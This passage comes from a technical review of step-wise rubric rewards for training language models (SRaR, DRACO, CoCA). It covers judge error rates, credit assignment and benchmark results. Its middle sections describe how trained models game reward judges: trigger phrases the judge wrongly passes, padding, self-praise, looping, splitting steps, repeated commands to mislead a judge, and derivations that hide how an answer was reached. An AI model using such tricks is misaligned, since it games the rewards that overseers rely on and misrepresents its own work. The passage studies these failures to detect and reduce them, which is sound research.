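If the judge identifies the right step with probability a, that step receives a(1 − FP − FN) of the credit it should get, and (1 − a)(1 − FP − FN) goes to other steps. With the estimates for SRaR, the right step gets 61%, other steps get 15%, and the remaining 24% is lost to wrong verdicts.

A response-level reward is less selective. In a four-step solution, RaR gives the right step the full 76% of the signal left after the judge's errors, but also gives each of the other three steps the same amount. SRaR gives the right step slightly less and the others far less. A judge that picked steps at random would treat all steps equally on average, as RaR does, so any judge that does better than chance should improve on response-level credit.

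The averages leave out the noise that misplaced credit adds. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group solve the problem about xy + 1/(xy) correctly, expanding the product in step 2 and subtracting the 2 in step 3. Each step earns 0.267 in every rollout, so no step should get a reward after normalization. If the judge mistakenly ties the expansion item to step 3 in one rollout, that step earns 0.533 instead. After normalization it gets +2.65, the largest reward possible in a group of eight, and step 3 in each of the other rollouts gets −0.38. This happens even though every verdict is right and only one step number is wrong.

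If the judge makes this error in all eight rollouts, it does no harm, because the rollouts tie again. The error can do harm if the judge makes it on some solutions but not on others that do the same thing in different words. Xie and colleagues didn't measure this inconsistency, since their repeated runs tested the judge on identical text.

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of misplaced credit by shuffling CoCA's relevance weights among the tokens of each response. The shuffling kept the verdicts, the budgets and the sizes of the token advantages, but broke the link between credit and content. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks.

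| How training spread each item's credit | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.3 |
| Evenly over all tokens, as in RaR | 60.3 |
| By weights averaged over the selected items | 61.7 |
| By each item's own weights, as in CoCA | 64.5 |
| By each item's weights, shuffled | 53.1 |

With shuffled credit, the model ended up worse than before training and 7.2 points below even spreading. This is surprising, because a random shuffle gives every token the same weight on average, so the average update should be the same as with even spreading. The gap presumably comes from the extra noise. If so, misplaced credit does harm even when it averages out, and a judge barely better than chance at naming steps could do more damage than RaR's single score.

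The shuffle is much harsher than the errors of SRaR's judge, because it breaks every link, while the judge differs from the annotators on about a fifth of steps. The shuffle can also give neighboring tokens within a phrase very different amounts, whereas an error by the judge moves a reward from one whole step to another. A closer test for SRaR would replace a fixed share of its step numbers with random ones and find the share at which its advantage over RaR disappears. Xie and colleagues didn't run this test.

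Zhu and colleagues also checked directly whether CoCA finds the right tokens. GPT-6 Astra marked the words that expressed or supported the content of an item in 1,000 pairs of items and responses, and the researchers reviewed 200 by hand. In 98.8% of the pairs, the marked words had a higher average relevance score than the rest of the response, but the average was at least twice as high in only 47.0% of medical pairs and 61.6% of scientific ones. So CoCA usually scores the right words higher, but much of each item's credit still goes to other words. The check also can't show what happens when a response leaves out the required content, since there are then few or no words to mark.

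### Training SRaR with other judges

Xie and colleagues also used SRaR to train Qwen3-8B with two other judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Minerva Math has its own column because it accounts for much of the difference.

| Method and judge | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Minerva Math (%) | Average of the other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaR, GPT-OSS-20B | 68.96 | 64.71 | 69.81 |
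| SRaR, GPT-OSS-20B | 72.53 | 64.71 | 74.10 |
| SRaR, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.86 | 66.54 | 71.73 |
| SRaR, Qwen3-4B | 71.00 | 58.46 | 73.51 |

SRaR beat RaR on average with all three judges, so it doesn't need a particular judge or a very strong one. It did slightly better with the 4-billion-parameter judge than with the 30-billion-parameter one. Leaving out Minerva Math, its average with the smaller judge was within 0.6 points of its average with the default judge. These results don't support Xie and colleagues' claim that the judge's capacity limits how much the model can gain from training.

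The experiment doesn't show how the judge's accuracy affects the outcome, because Xie and colleagues compared only the default judge with human annotators. The small judge may be less accurate, or it may be just as good at checking short, specific items when the rubric already supplies the correct intermediate results. Xie and colleagues also didn't rerun RaR with the other two judges. If a judge's preferences affect both methods equally, the differences from the RaR row combine the effect of the judge with the effect of step credit.

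If the result hardly depends on the judge, either SRaR tolerates errors well or much of its gain doesn't depend on getting the steps right. The second explanation is plausible because the variant of SRaR with a merged reward, which may not distinguish between steps at all, kept 3.10 points of the 3.57-point lead over RaR.

Normalization removes an error that the judge makes on every rollout in a group, because such an error shifts the mean. An error on a single rollout survives normalization and can grow to 2.65. Such errors average out only over many groups and updates. Xie and colleagues therefore have it backwards when they explain the tolerance for noise by saying that noise "uncorrelated across rollouts averages out during normalization", though elsewhere in the paper they correctly describe normalization as a protection against systematic bias.

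### Thin evidence for each step

DRACO's step scores are sensitive to errors for a different reason. The typical step is cited by only one rubric item, and only 0.6% of steps have ten or more citations. When a step is cited once, one wrong verdict changes its quality score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the judge errs on 10% of verdicts, such a step gets the wrong score 10% of the time. With three citations and independent errors, the majority verdict would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

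A wrong score does less harm here than in SRaR, because it can shift credit or blame to another step but can't turn credit into blame or blame into credit. Two wrong citations matter less in a long rollout with many cited steps than in a rollout where only three steps share the total.

We can't tell from the trained agent's success whether the credit reaches the right steps. Gandhi and colleagues note that a policy can improve even when the wrong steps get credit, and can fail to improve when the right ones do. In one of their own experiments, the agent's success rate on AppWorld's normal test rose from 69.4% before training to 74.0% after training with random numbers in place of the rubric reward. DRACO reached 85.3%, so its reward clearly carries information, but some improvement is possible with a reward that carries none.

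The effect can be much larger. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. SRaR and DRACO were both trained only on Qwen models, so comparisons with other rewards on the same model are more informative than gains over the untrained model. Showing that credit reaches the right steps would require human labels for each step.

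### Ways to reduce the error

The simplest remedy, running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict, would do little for SRaR's judge because its repeated verdicts already agree 98.3% of the time. Three runs would cost about three times as much and leave nearly all of the judge's disagreements with the annotators in place.

A stricter rule can help when a judge is too lenient. When Gandhi and colleagues used the policy as its own judge, they scored each rollout three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three times. If the errors were independent, this would cut false passes from 30.4% to 2.8% and raise false fails from 1.3% to 3.8%. By the formula, the preserved signal would then rise from 68% to 93%. If the judge makes the same mistakes each time, the rule changes nothing. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure the error rate under this rule, so it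 is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

They did measure the effect on the trained agent. The table compares the percentage of tasks it solved when trained with the three-run judge, which also reasoned before answering, and with a single run without reasoning.

| Test | One run, no reasoning | Three runs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 54.3 | 61.0 |
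| τ-bench banking | 18.6 | 21.1 |

Because both changes were made together, the reasoning alone could explain the gain. The share of challenge tasks solved in all three attempts barely changed, from 36.7% to 36.9%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the agent solved 85.3% of the normal tasks, but that difference doesn't come only from the verdicts, because the judge also wrote and merged the rubric items. The policy was worse at both writing and merging them. In a replay of the merging prompts, it kept 15.3 items per group, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4, and a smaller share of its items had a failure to learn from.

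A panel of different models can correct errors that one model repeats. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design proposals, uses nine language models to score each answer against human-verified criteria. If nine judges each erred independently 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The overlap in errors that Gupta and Joshi describe removes most of this benefit. They report one study in which methods for combining correlated judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and another in which such methods beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study tested a panel during reinforcement learning, where nine judges would have to read every rollout.

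Researchers can also estimate the judge's error rates and correct the update for them. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from one such method with real checkers of final answers. In SRaR, the correction would have to come after normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction would restore the average size of the reward but also amplify the noise, and it wouldn't move credit from a wrong step to the right one.

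A program could replace the judge for items that contain an equation. The expansion item in the running example is (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = xy + 2 + 1/(xy). A program can test the policy's version by substituting numbers. With x = 2 and y = 3, the product is 8.17, while the faulty expansion xy + 1/(xy) gives 6.17. The program can also identify the step exactly from the equation's position in the response.

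On final answers to MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker had no false passes and 10.4% false fails, so it preserved about 90% of the signal, compared with 50% for the language model in the earlier table. But the accuracy of such checkers depends on how they parse notation. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Intermediate equations vary more in form than final answers do, so a step checker would probably reject even more correct work. A language model could review only the rejections, as TinyV does for final answers. TinyV gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

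Formal proof languages such as Lean go further, because a program can verify every inference. But the solution must first be translated into Lean, which can't check whether the translated statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into Lean and then proves them. Many rubric items can't be reduced to an equation or a formal statement. A program can confirm that an expansion is correct, but a judge must still decide whether a medical reply explains clearly enough when to go to hospital.

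## How models in training exploit rubric and step rewards

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rate on a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses drift towards whatever the judge passes. In the earlier problem about xy + 1/(xy), suppose the judge passes any expansion followed by the words "as direct expansion confirms", even when the 2 is missing. If one response in a hundred contains the phrase, this flaw barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. But a faulty expansion with the phrase scores higher than one without it, so each update makes the phrase more likely. Training can find such flaws without the policy understanding the judge, because it samples many responses and reinforces the best-scoring ones.

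Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. In the same experiments, the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This makes the high consistency of SRaR's judge less reassuring, because a policy can more easily learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

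### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in training with response-level rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the policy's responses against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to pass and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

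With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and ended about 25 points higher when trained with the weak medical judge.

A rising share of wrong passes doesn't prove that the judge made more mistakes. Suppose it newly passes 100 items between two checkpoints, 39 of them wrongly. If the policy then improves more slowly, so that the next new passes include 39 wrong ones but only 21 right ones, the share rises from 39% to 65%. The reward curves are better evidence. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's leveled off, so undeserved credit was accumulating. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the weak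 medical judge peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gains to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrong passes by cause. In 36% of cases the judge passed a compound item when the response met only part of it, in 35% it credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted content that was merely related to the item. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The errors on compound items are another reason to write atomic ones.

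The paper's figures also correct two rows of the earlier table of judges. In medicine, the weak judge's 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false fails are shares of all verdicts, since they and its 82.9% agreement add up to 100%. The judge preserved at most about 66% of the signal in medicine and 57% in science, rather than the earlier 83% and 76%, whatever share of the items the responses met. SRaR's judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the panel on about 90% of verdicts, close to the strong judge's 92%.

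*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a second judge on separate benchmarks. On difficult medical questions, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that never change, especially those with generic items. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every question by opening each answer with a bulleted summary.

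Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each update, using the same selection for every rollout in a group. On science questions, the second judge's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak when training ignored half the items, compared with 21.5 points when it used them all. DRACO's task-specific rubrics may have a similar benefit, because they change each time a task comes up. But new items don't help against a bias that the judge applies to every item.

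### What a stronger judge did not fix

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it rated general quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

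The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to items that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to items about being correct or avoiding something. A policy can earn most of that weight by writing more, and responses grew to 2.8 times their original length. Even a better judge can't penalize a false claim that no rubric item mentions. The exact preference rate should be treated with some caution, because the panel's instructions for rating without a rubric were to mark down long answers with several errors, which favors the untrained model's shorter responses.

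SRaR's rubrics are less lopsided because PITFALL items have as large a budget as BONUS items and a larger one than SUGGEST items. But most of its rubrics name only one mistake, so the step reward can miss other errors.

### Judges with a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a particular irrelevant feature. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs, one for each pairing of four such features with two datasets.

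The time it took varied widely. Wang and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio from the first 60 updates, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Update at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
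| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A certain layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Models adopted features that accompany good work early, presumably because training for quality makes these features more common anyway. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible. It suggests that the riskiest biases in a reasoning judge concern habits like re-checking a result. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The HealthBench policy that learned it scored 36.1%, compared with 47.4% for the policy trained without a bonus and 42.8% for the untrained model.

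The bonus was large, because Wang and colleagues counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Smaller and larger bonuses changed when the exploits began but not their order. Half of the exploits began after update 300, while SRaR trained for 200 updates and DRACO for 100. Updates in different experiments aren't equivalent, but short runs may end before the slower exploits appear.

The training score alone can't be used to detect exploitation, because it rises whether or not the model is exploiting the reward. Wang and colleagues had more success with an AI agent that compared early and late responses without access to the clean score. On average, it located the start of exploitation to within 20 updates.

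### A judge that grows more lenient

A judge's accuracy can also fall without any exploitation. In the replay described earlier, DRACO's policy rescored rollouts from a run that GPT-5.4 had judged. Gandhi and colleagues found that the policy grew more lenient as training progressed. In the first quarter of training, it passed 22.1% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed. In the last quarter it passed 34.9%, while its false fails stayed flat. By the earlier formula, the preserved signal fell from about 77% to about 64%.

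GPT-5.4 supplied the rewards in this run, so training did not reward the policy for fooling its own judging. The policy may have become a more lenient judge as a side effect of training, or the cases may have become harder to judge. GPT-5.4 marked 31.5% of items as failures early in the run and 23.8% later, and the remaining failures were probably subtler. Having the last checkpoint judge the early cases would distinguish between the two explanations. Either would be a problem for a policy that judges its own work, because the reward would become less informative as training went on.

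Better responses are generally harder to judge. In a test outside training that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model checking answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

Xie and colleagues compared SRaR's judge with human annotators across checkpoints from update 20 to update 200, so they could have looked for such a decline. But they published only the pooled agreement, which would not show a fall over time.

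### Looping under RaR and SRaR

Xie and colleagues present looping, in which a model keeps revising its work without reaching a conclusion, as a way of exploiting rubric rewards. They sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, or 960 per model. A response counted as looping if it met any of four conditions:

- It contained more than 20 self-correction phrases.
- The header "### Step 1" appeared more than once.
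- It repeated other step headings.
- More than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates.

| Model | Self-correction phrases per response | Looping responses (%) | Accuracy when not looping (%) | Accuracy when looping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 56.8 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| RaR | 25.4 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 24.2 |
| SRaR | 14.8 | 26.5 | 52.8 | 42.5 |

They argue that a rubric score rewards visible effort, so the model trained with RaR learned to revise endlessly. The first row doesn't fit this account, because the untrained model looped more often than the RaR model.

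RaR training changed the kind of looping. The untrained model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so at most about 4% of its responses can have contained more than 20. More than half must therefore have counted as looping because of repeated headings or paragraphs. These responses were right more often than the others, so the definition of looping may include fairly harmless repetition. Under RaR, the average rose to 25.4 phrases, and looping responses were right less than half as often as the rest. Hard problems probably explain part of that gap, since they cause both more revision and more wrong answers.

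It is unclear whether the rubric caused the increase, because Xie and colleagues trained a model on final answers alone but give no looping figures for it. An outcome reward also encourages revision, since each new attempt is another chance to get the right answer. With a rubric, a new attempt is also a chance to meet a missed item, but neither rubric printed in the paper rewards re-checking itself. The best hint that rubrics have a separate effect is that Qwen3-32B gave longer responses after training with either RaR or SRaR than after answer-only training.

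The comparison between RaR and SRaR is more reliable, because both used the same rubrics and judge. SRaR nearly halved the looping rate, and on the fifth of OlympiadBench problems where the untrained model's responses were longest, its responses averaged 3,645 tokens against 5,933 for RaR. Xie and colleagues suggest that separate rewards let the model move on from a finished step instead of returning to it. The benefit may not extend to larger models, since response lengths under the two methods were similar at 32 billion parameters. SRaR's figure of 14.8 self-correction phrases is also still about 16 times the untrained model's, so step credit reduced their use without eliminating it.

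The looping figures imply an overall accuracy of 39.4% for RaR on AIME 2025, but the paper's main results give 43.2%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples.

### What step attribution changes

Mahmoud, Yang, Wang and their colleagues all studied response-level rewards, so arguments about how models exploit step-wise rewards must rely mostly on how those rewards work. Xie and colleagues show that SRaR's rubric scores improved throughout training, but the same judge gave both the scores and the rewards, so the curves would look much the same if the policy had been exploiting the judge. SRaR's higher benchmark accuracy makes wholesale exploitation unlikely, but only a second judge could reveal milder exploitation.

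Step attribution should reduce the reward for padding. When a judge wrongly passes an item under RaR, every token in the response gets credit, including filler. SRaR credits only one step, so filler in other steps gets none. Having to name a step might also make the judge less likely to credit a claim that the response only implies, since there is no step to point to. Nobody seems to have tested this.

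Within the chosen step, however, a trick can earn a larger reward than under RaR, because normalization enlarges a difference when it is the only one at that step. Suppose a phrase fools the judge on one item and nothing else varies at that step. If one rollout in a group of eight uses the phrase, its step gets +2.65. If four use it, each gets +1, and if all eight do, the reward is 0. The incentive is therefore strongest when the trick is rare and disappears only when every rollout uses it. Even then, the step reward does not discourage the trick.

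In mathematics, the outcome reward limits how much such tricks can gain, because a policy that neglects the answer loses half of its reward signal. DRACO has no such check. Its total credit per rollout is fixed, so a trick in one step can't raise it, but a rubric item wrongly marked as passed still raises the score used to set that total.

Step rewards also give the policy an incentive to move the boundaries between steps, as in SRaR's collapse into a single step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a process reward model. Depending on the reward formula, the policies split their work into needless sub-steps or put everything into one step. One of their formulas includes the share of correct steps, which rewards splitting correct steps. A solution with two correct steps and one wrong step scores 2/3 on that part, but cutting each correct step in two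 raises the score to 4/5 with no change in the reasoning.

Models can also collect process rewards by repeating themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to write critiques and earned part of its reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training it began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. SRaR's checklist offers some protection because it counts each item only once, however often the solution repeats the step.

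*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives a similar example for coding agents. If a criterion asks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. To prevent this, the paper uses programs that check each tool call for such patterns and give it either −1 or 0, so that no behavior can earn a positive reward from the check. SRaR's normalization would remove that protection. If one of eight rollouts got −1 and the rest got 0, those seven would each end up with +0.38.

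Rewarding visible reasoning may also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A policy that remembers an answer could learn to write a convincing derivation before stating it, which would hide the miracle step instead of removing it. Sound reasoning is still worth rewarding, because a reader can check a derivation wherever the answer came from. But a valid derivation supports the answer without showing how the model reached it. Xie and colleagues' "Faithful Reasoning Rate" counts solutions in which the answer and every written step are correct, so it doesn't test whether those steps are how the model reached its answer.

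## What training with step-wise rubric rewards has achieved

SRaR's main results are in mathematics. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both with thinking mode off, and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. They also reimplemented RGR-GRPO, which gives full reward to any response with the right facts, and GRPO-VPS, which uses no rubric and scores each step by how much it raises the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer.

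| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO, answers only | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| GRPO-VPS | 61.68 | 61.40 |
| RGR-GRPO | 63.24 | 67.73 |
| DAPO, answers only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| RaR | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

SRaR beat RaR by 3.57 points at 8 billion parameters and by 2.75 at 32 billion. RaR beat DAPO, which rewards only the final answer, by 1.70 and 0.75 points, so the same rubrics raised scores much more when SRaR used them.

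SRaR's leads of 8 to 14 points over GRPO-VPS and RGR-GRPO are harder to interpret, so the comparison with RaR is more informative. GRPO and DAPO both reward only final answers, yet DAPO scored 9 to 11 points higher, which shows how much other training settings matter. Xie and colleagues say they trained every method with the same recipe, but their reimplementations of GRPO-VPS and RGR-GRPO scored well below DAPO.

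### Where the gains fall

The table breaks down SRaR's gain over RaR. Each model answered every problem 32 times on the two AIME exams and AMC, and once on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Responses scored per model | Gain at 8B (points) | Gain at 32B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 960 | 3.65 | 0.52 |
| AIME 2025 | 960 | 5.83 | 0.83 |
| AMC 2023 | 1,280 | 4.53 | 0.55 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
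| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 5.64 | 7.42 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, 85% of the total gain came from Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and scores on the other four benchmarks each changed by less than a point. The gain on Minerva Math was 18 problems, and the standard error of a single score on that test is nearly 3 points.

Xie and colleagues argue that step credit helps most on problems with long solutions. At 8 billion parameters, the gain on a benchmark correlates strongly with the average number of steps in its solutions (r = 0.91), but this is across only six benchmarks, and the larger model's results don't fit the pattern. At 32 billion parameters, the model gained 6.62 points on Minerva Math, which has the shortest solutions at 1.6 steps on average, and 0.83 points on AIME 2025, which averages 3.6 steps.

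A comparison within OlympiadBench better supports Xie and colleagues' argument. They sorted its problems into fifths by the length of the untrained model's responses. SRaR's lead over RaR grew from 0.7 points in the shortest fifth to 13.4 in the longest, or about 18 of the 135 problems in that fifth. Length also matters because the test cut off responses at 10,240 tokens. In all three RaR solutions to AIME 2025 problems that they print, the model kept revising until its response broke off without an answer.

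SRaR's lead on AIME 2025 seems to depend a good deal on looping. Responses that didn't loop were about equally accurate under the two methods, so the lead came from SRaR looping less often and being right more often when it did loop. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may loop on different problems, but some of the gain probably comes from finishing solutions rather than from reasoning better within them.

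### One type of rubric item at a time

Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Their closest equivalent to repeated runs is a set of tests in which they trained Qwen3-8B with only one type of rubric item. In each row of the table, RaR and SRaR used the same items, judge, problems and training settings.

| Items in the rubric | RaR (%) | SRaR (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
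| SUGGEST only | 68.53 | 71.39 | 2.86 |
| PITFALL only | 67.69 | 71.97 | 4.28 |
| BONUS only | 68.00 | 70.89 | 2.89 |
| All three | 68.96 | 72.53 | 3.57 |

All four RaR averages are below 69%, and all four SRaR averages are above 70.8%. The two SRaR runs with other judges also averaged above 70.8%. A lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gain. This is the best evidence in the paper that SRaR improves on RaR. Results on single benchmarks are much less stable. On Minerva Math, SRaR was 4.78 points ahead of RaR with SUGGEST items and 4.04 points behind with PITFALL items.

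Xie and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from step-wise credit. The tests rule out the rubric items and the judge as its source. But SRaR differs from RaR in three ways, and the tests change all three at once. SRaR ties verdicts to steps, normalizes them by step number and adds them to a separate outcome advantage. The variant with a merged reward kept most of the lead, so it is uncertain which of these differences matters.

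The choice of items also matters oddly little. A reward based on BONUS items alone scored 3.63 points above answer-only DAPO and only half a point below SUGGEST items alone. This is surprising because BONUS items should give little information about most steps. About a third of the rubrics have none, and in the 100 rollouts that the researchers checked by hand, right-answer solutions met only 12.5% of their BONUS items and wrong-answer solutions met none.

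Even a little information about steps may produce a large gain, or part of the gain may come from something that all the SRaR runs share, regardless of the judge's verdicts. Training SRaR with random verdicts would help distinguish these explanations, especially since random rewards have improved Qwen models before.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained for a single pass on random subsets of their data, from 1,000 to 16,000 problems. Between the smallest and largest subsets, accuracy rose from 22.29% to 37.19% on AIME 2025 and from 70.70% to 87.34% on AMC 2023. With 128 problems per update, the models trained on more data also trained for longer, from about 8 updates to about 125. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of more rubric data, which Xie and colleagues credit for the rise. With 1,000 problems, the model scored slightly below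 the untrained model's 23.33% and 72.03%, although they write that this amount already brings "meaningful gains".

### Right answers with every step right

Step credit is meant to produce sounder reasoning as well as more correct answers. Xie and colleagues measured this with the Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of responses that have a correct answer and no step marked wrong. Each model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2025 once, and a judge marked every step.

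| Model | Right answer, all steps right | Right answer, a wrong step | Wrong answer, all steps right | Wrong answer, a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| RaR | 10 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| SRaR | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

The rate rose from 34.5% under RaR (10 of 29 problems) to 46.7% under SRaR (14 of 30). The researchers excluded one RaR response because they could not find any steps in it. A gap of four problems could easily arise by chance. Half of it comes from SRaR getting two more answers right, and only the other half from two RaR answers that were right but had faulty steps.

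In Xie and colleagues' table, SRaR and the untrained model both have no faulty steps in their right-answer solutions, though the paper describes SRaR as the only model to achieve this. The untrained model had four right answers. The judge was also fairly lenient. It passed every step in 7 of the 33 wrong-answer solutions from the two trained models, so it could have missed faults in right-answer solutions too. It marked 85.2% of SRaR's individual steps correct, compared with 80.8% of RaR's. This also favors SRaR, but it comes from the same 30 problems and the same judge.

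### Code generation

To test SRaR outside mathematics, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 programming problems. They wrote the rubrics as before and replaced the answer check with unit tests.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | DAPO (%) | RaR (%) | SRaR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 22.93 | 40.07 | 40.93 | 41.93 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.49 | 87.80 | 87.80 | 87.98 |
| MBPP+ | 68.78 | 77.25 | 75.13 | 76.60 |
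| TACO | 12.59 | 30.69 | 29.52 | 30.72 |

SRaR beat RaR on all four benchmarks, by 0.18 to 1.47 points. The gain on HumanEval+ equals less than one of its 164 problems. Compared with DAPO, which needs no rubrics or judge, SRaR scored 1.86 points higher on LiveCodeBench, about the same on HumanEval+ and TACO, and 0.65 points lower on MBPP+. Its average over the four is about 0.4 points higher than DAPO's, while RaR's is 0.6 points lower. In code, then, the gain from crediting steps mostly made up for what response-level rubric rewards had lost relative to DAPO.

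Xie and colleagues see the same link between solution length and SRaR's gains here, since the gains were largest on LiveCodeBench and TACO. But the gains were largest there only relative to the untrained model, and DAPO, which gives no step credit, shows nearly the same pattern. SRaR's largest gain over RaR was on MBPP+.

### Agents trained without an outcome check

In DRACO, an agent trained only on rubric verdicts did better than one trained on the true outcome. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks and tested it on AppWorld's two test sets and on the banking part of τ-bench, a customer service simulation not used in training. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved per attempt.

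| Training | AppWorld normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld challenge (417 tasks) | τ-bench banking (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| True outcome, from unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, no step credit | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Task-specific rubrics, no step credit | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| DRACO, judged by GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO, judged by the policy | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

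On the normal test, DRACO gained 15.9 points over the untrained model, but a fixed rubric without step credit gained 11.7. The fourth and fifth rows differ only in step credit, which added 3.2 points on the normal test and 2.2 on the challenge test. Nearly two thirds of that 3.2-point gain came from the 48 tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose by 7.2 points, compared with 1.4 on easy tasks and 2.0 on hard ones.

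Step credit contributed little to the transfer to τ-bench. Rubric rewards without it raised the score from 15.8% to 19.7%, and adding it raised the score by another 0.7 points, which is less than one task.

DRACO's lead over training on the true outcome has two plausible explanations. First, the unit tests gave each rollout only a pass or a fail, so a group of six rollouts that all passed or all failed gave the policy no training signal. A rubric can still rank the rollouts in such a group. Second, the rubric items came from GPT-5.4, a different model from the policy, and they add information about how these tasks go wrong. When the policy wrote and judged its own rubrics, the lead on the normal test shrank from 5.3 points to 1.1.

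Training mostly made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. The share of normal tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 47.6% to 72.8%, while the share it solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 3.9 points.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose score on the normal test rose from 35.7% to 62.9%. SALT, another method that assigns credit to steps but learns from true outcomes, reached 66.2% with the same model. Gandhi and colleagues ran no ablations on this model, so how much step credit contributed to its gain is unknown. They tested each finished model several times but, as they acknowledge, did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

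### Medicine and science

CoCA provides the cleanest test of how credit is assigned across tokens, because with equal token weights it becomes RaR. Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on about 18,000 medical and 18,000 scientific questions. CoCA averaged 64.5% over seven benchmarks, 4.2 points above RaR, with gains of about 5.5 points in medicine and 2.5 in science.

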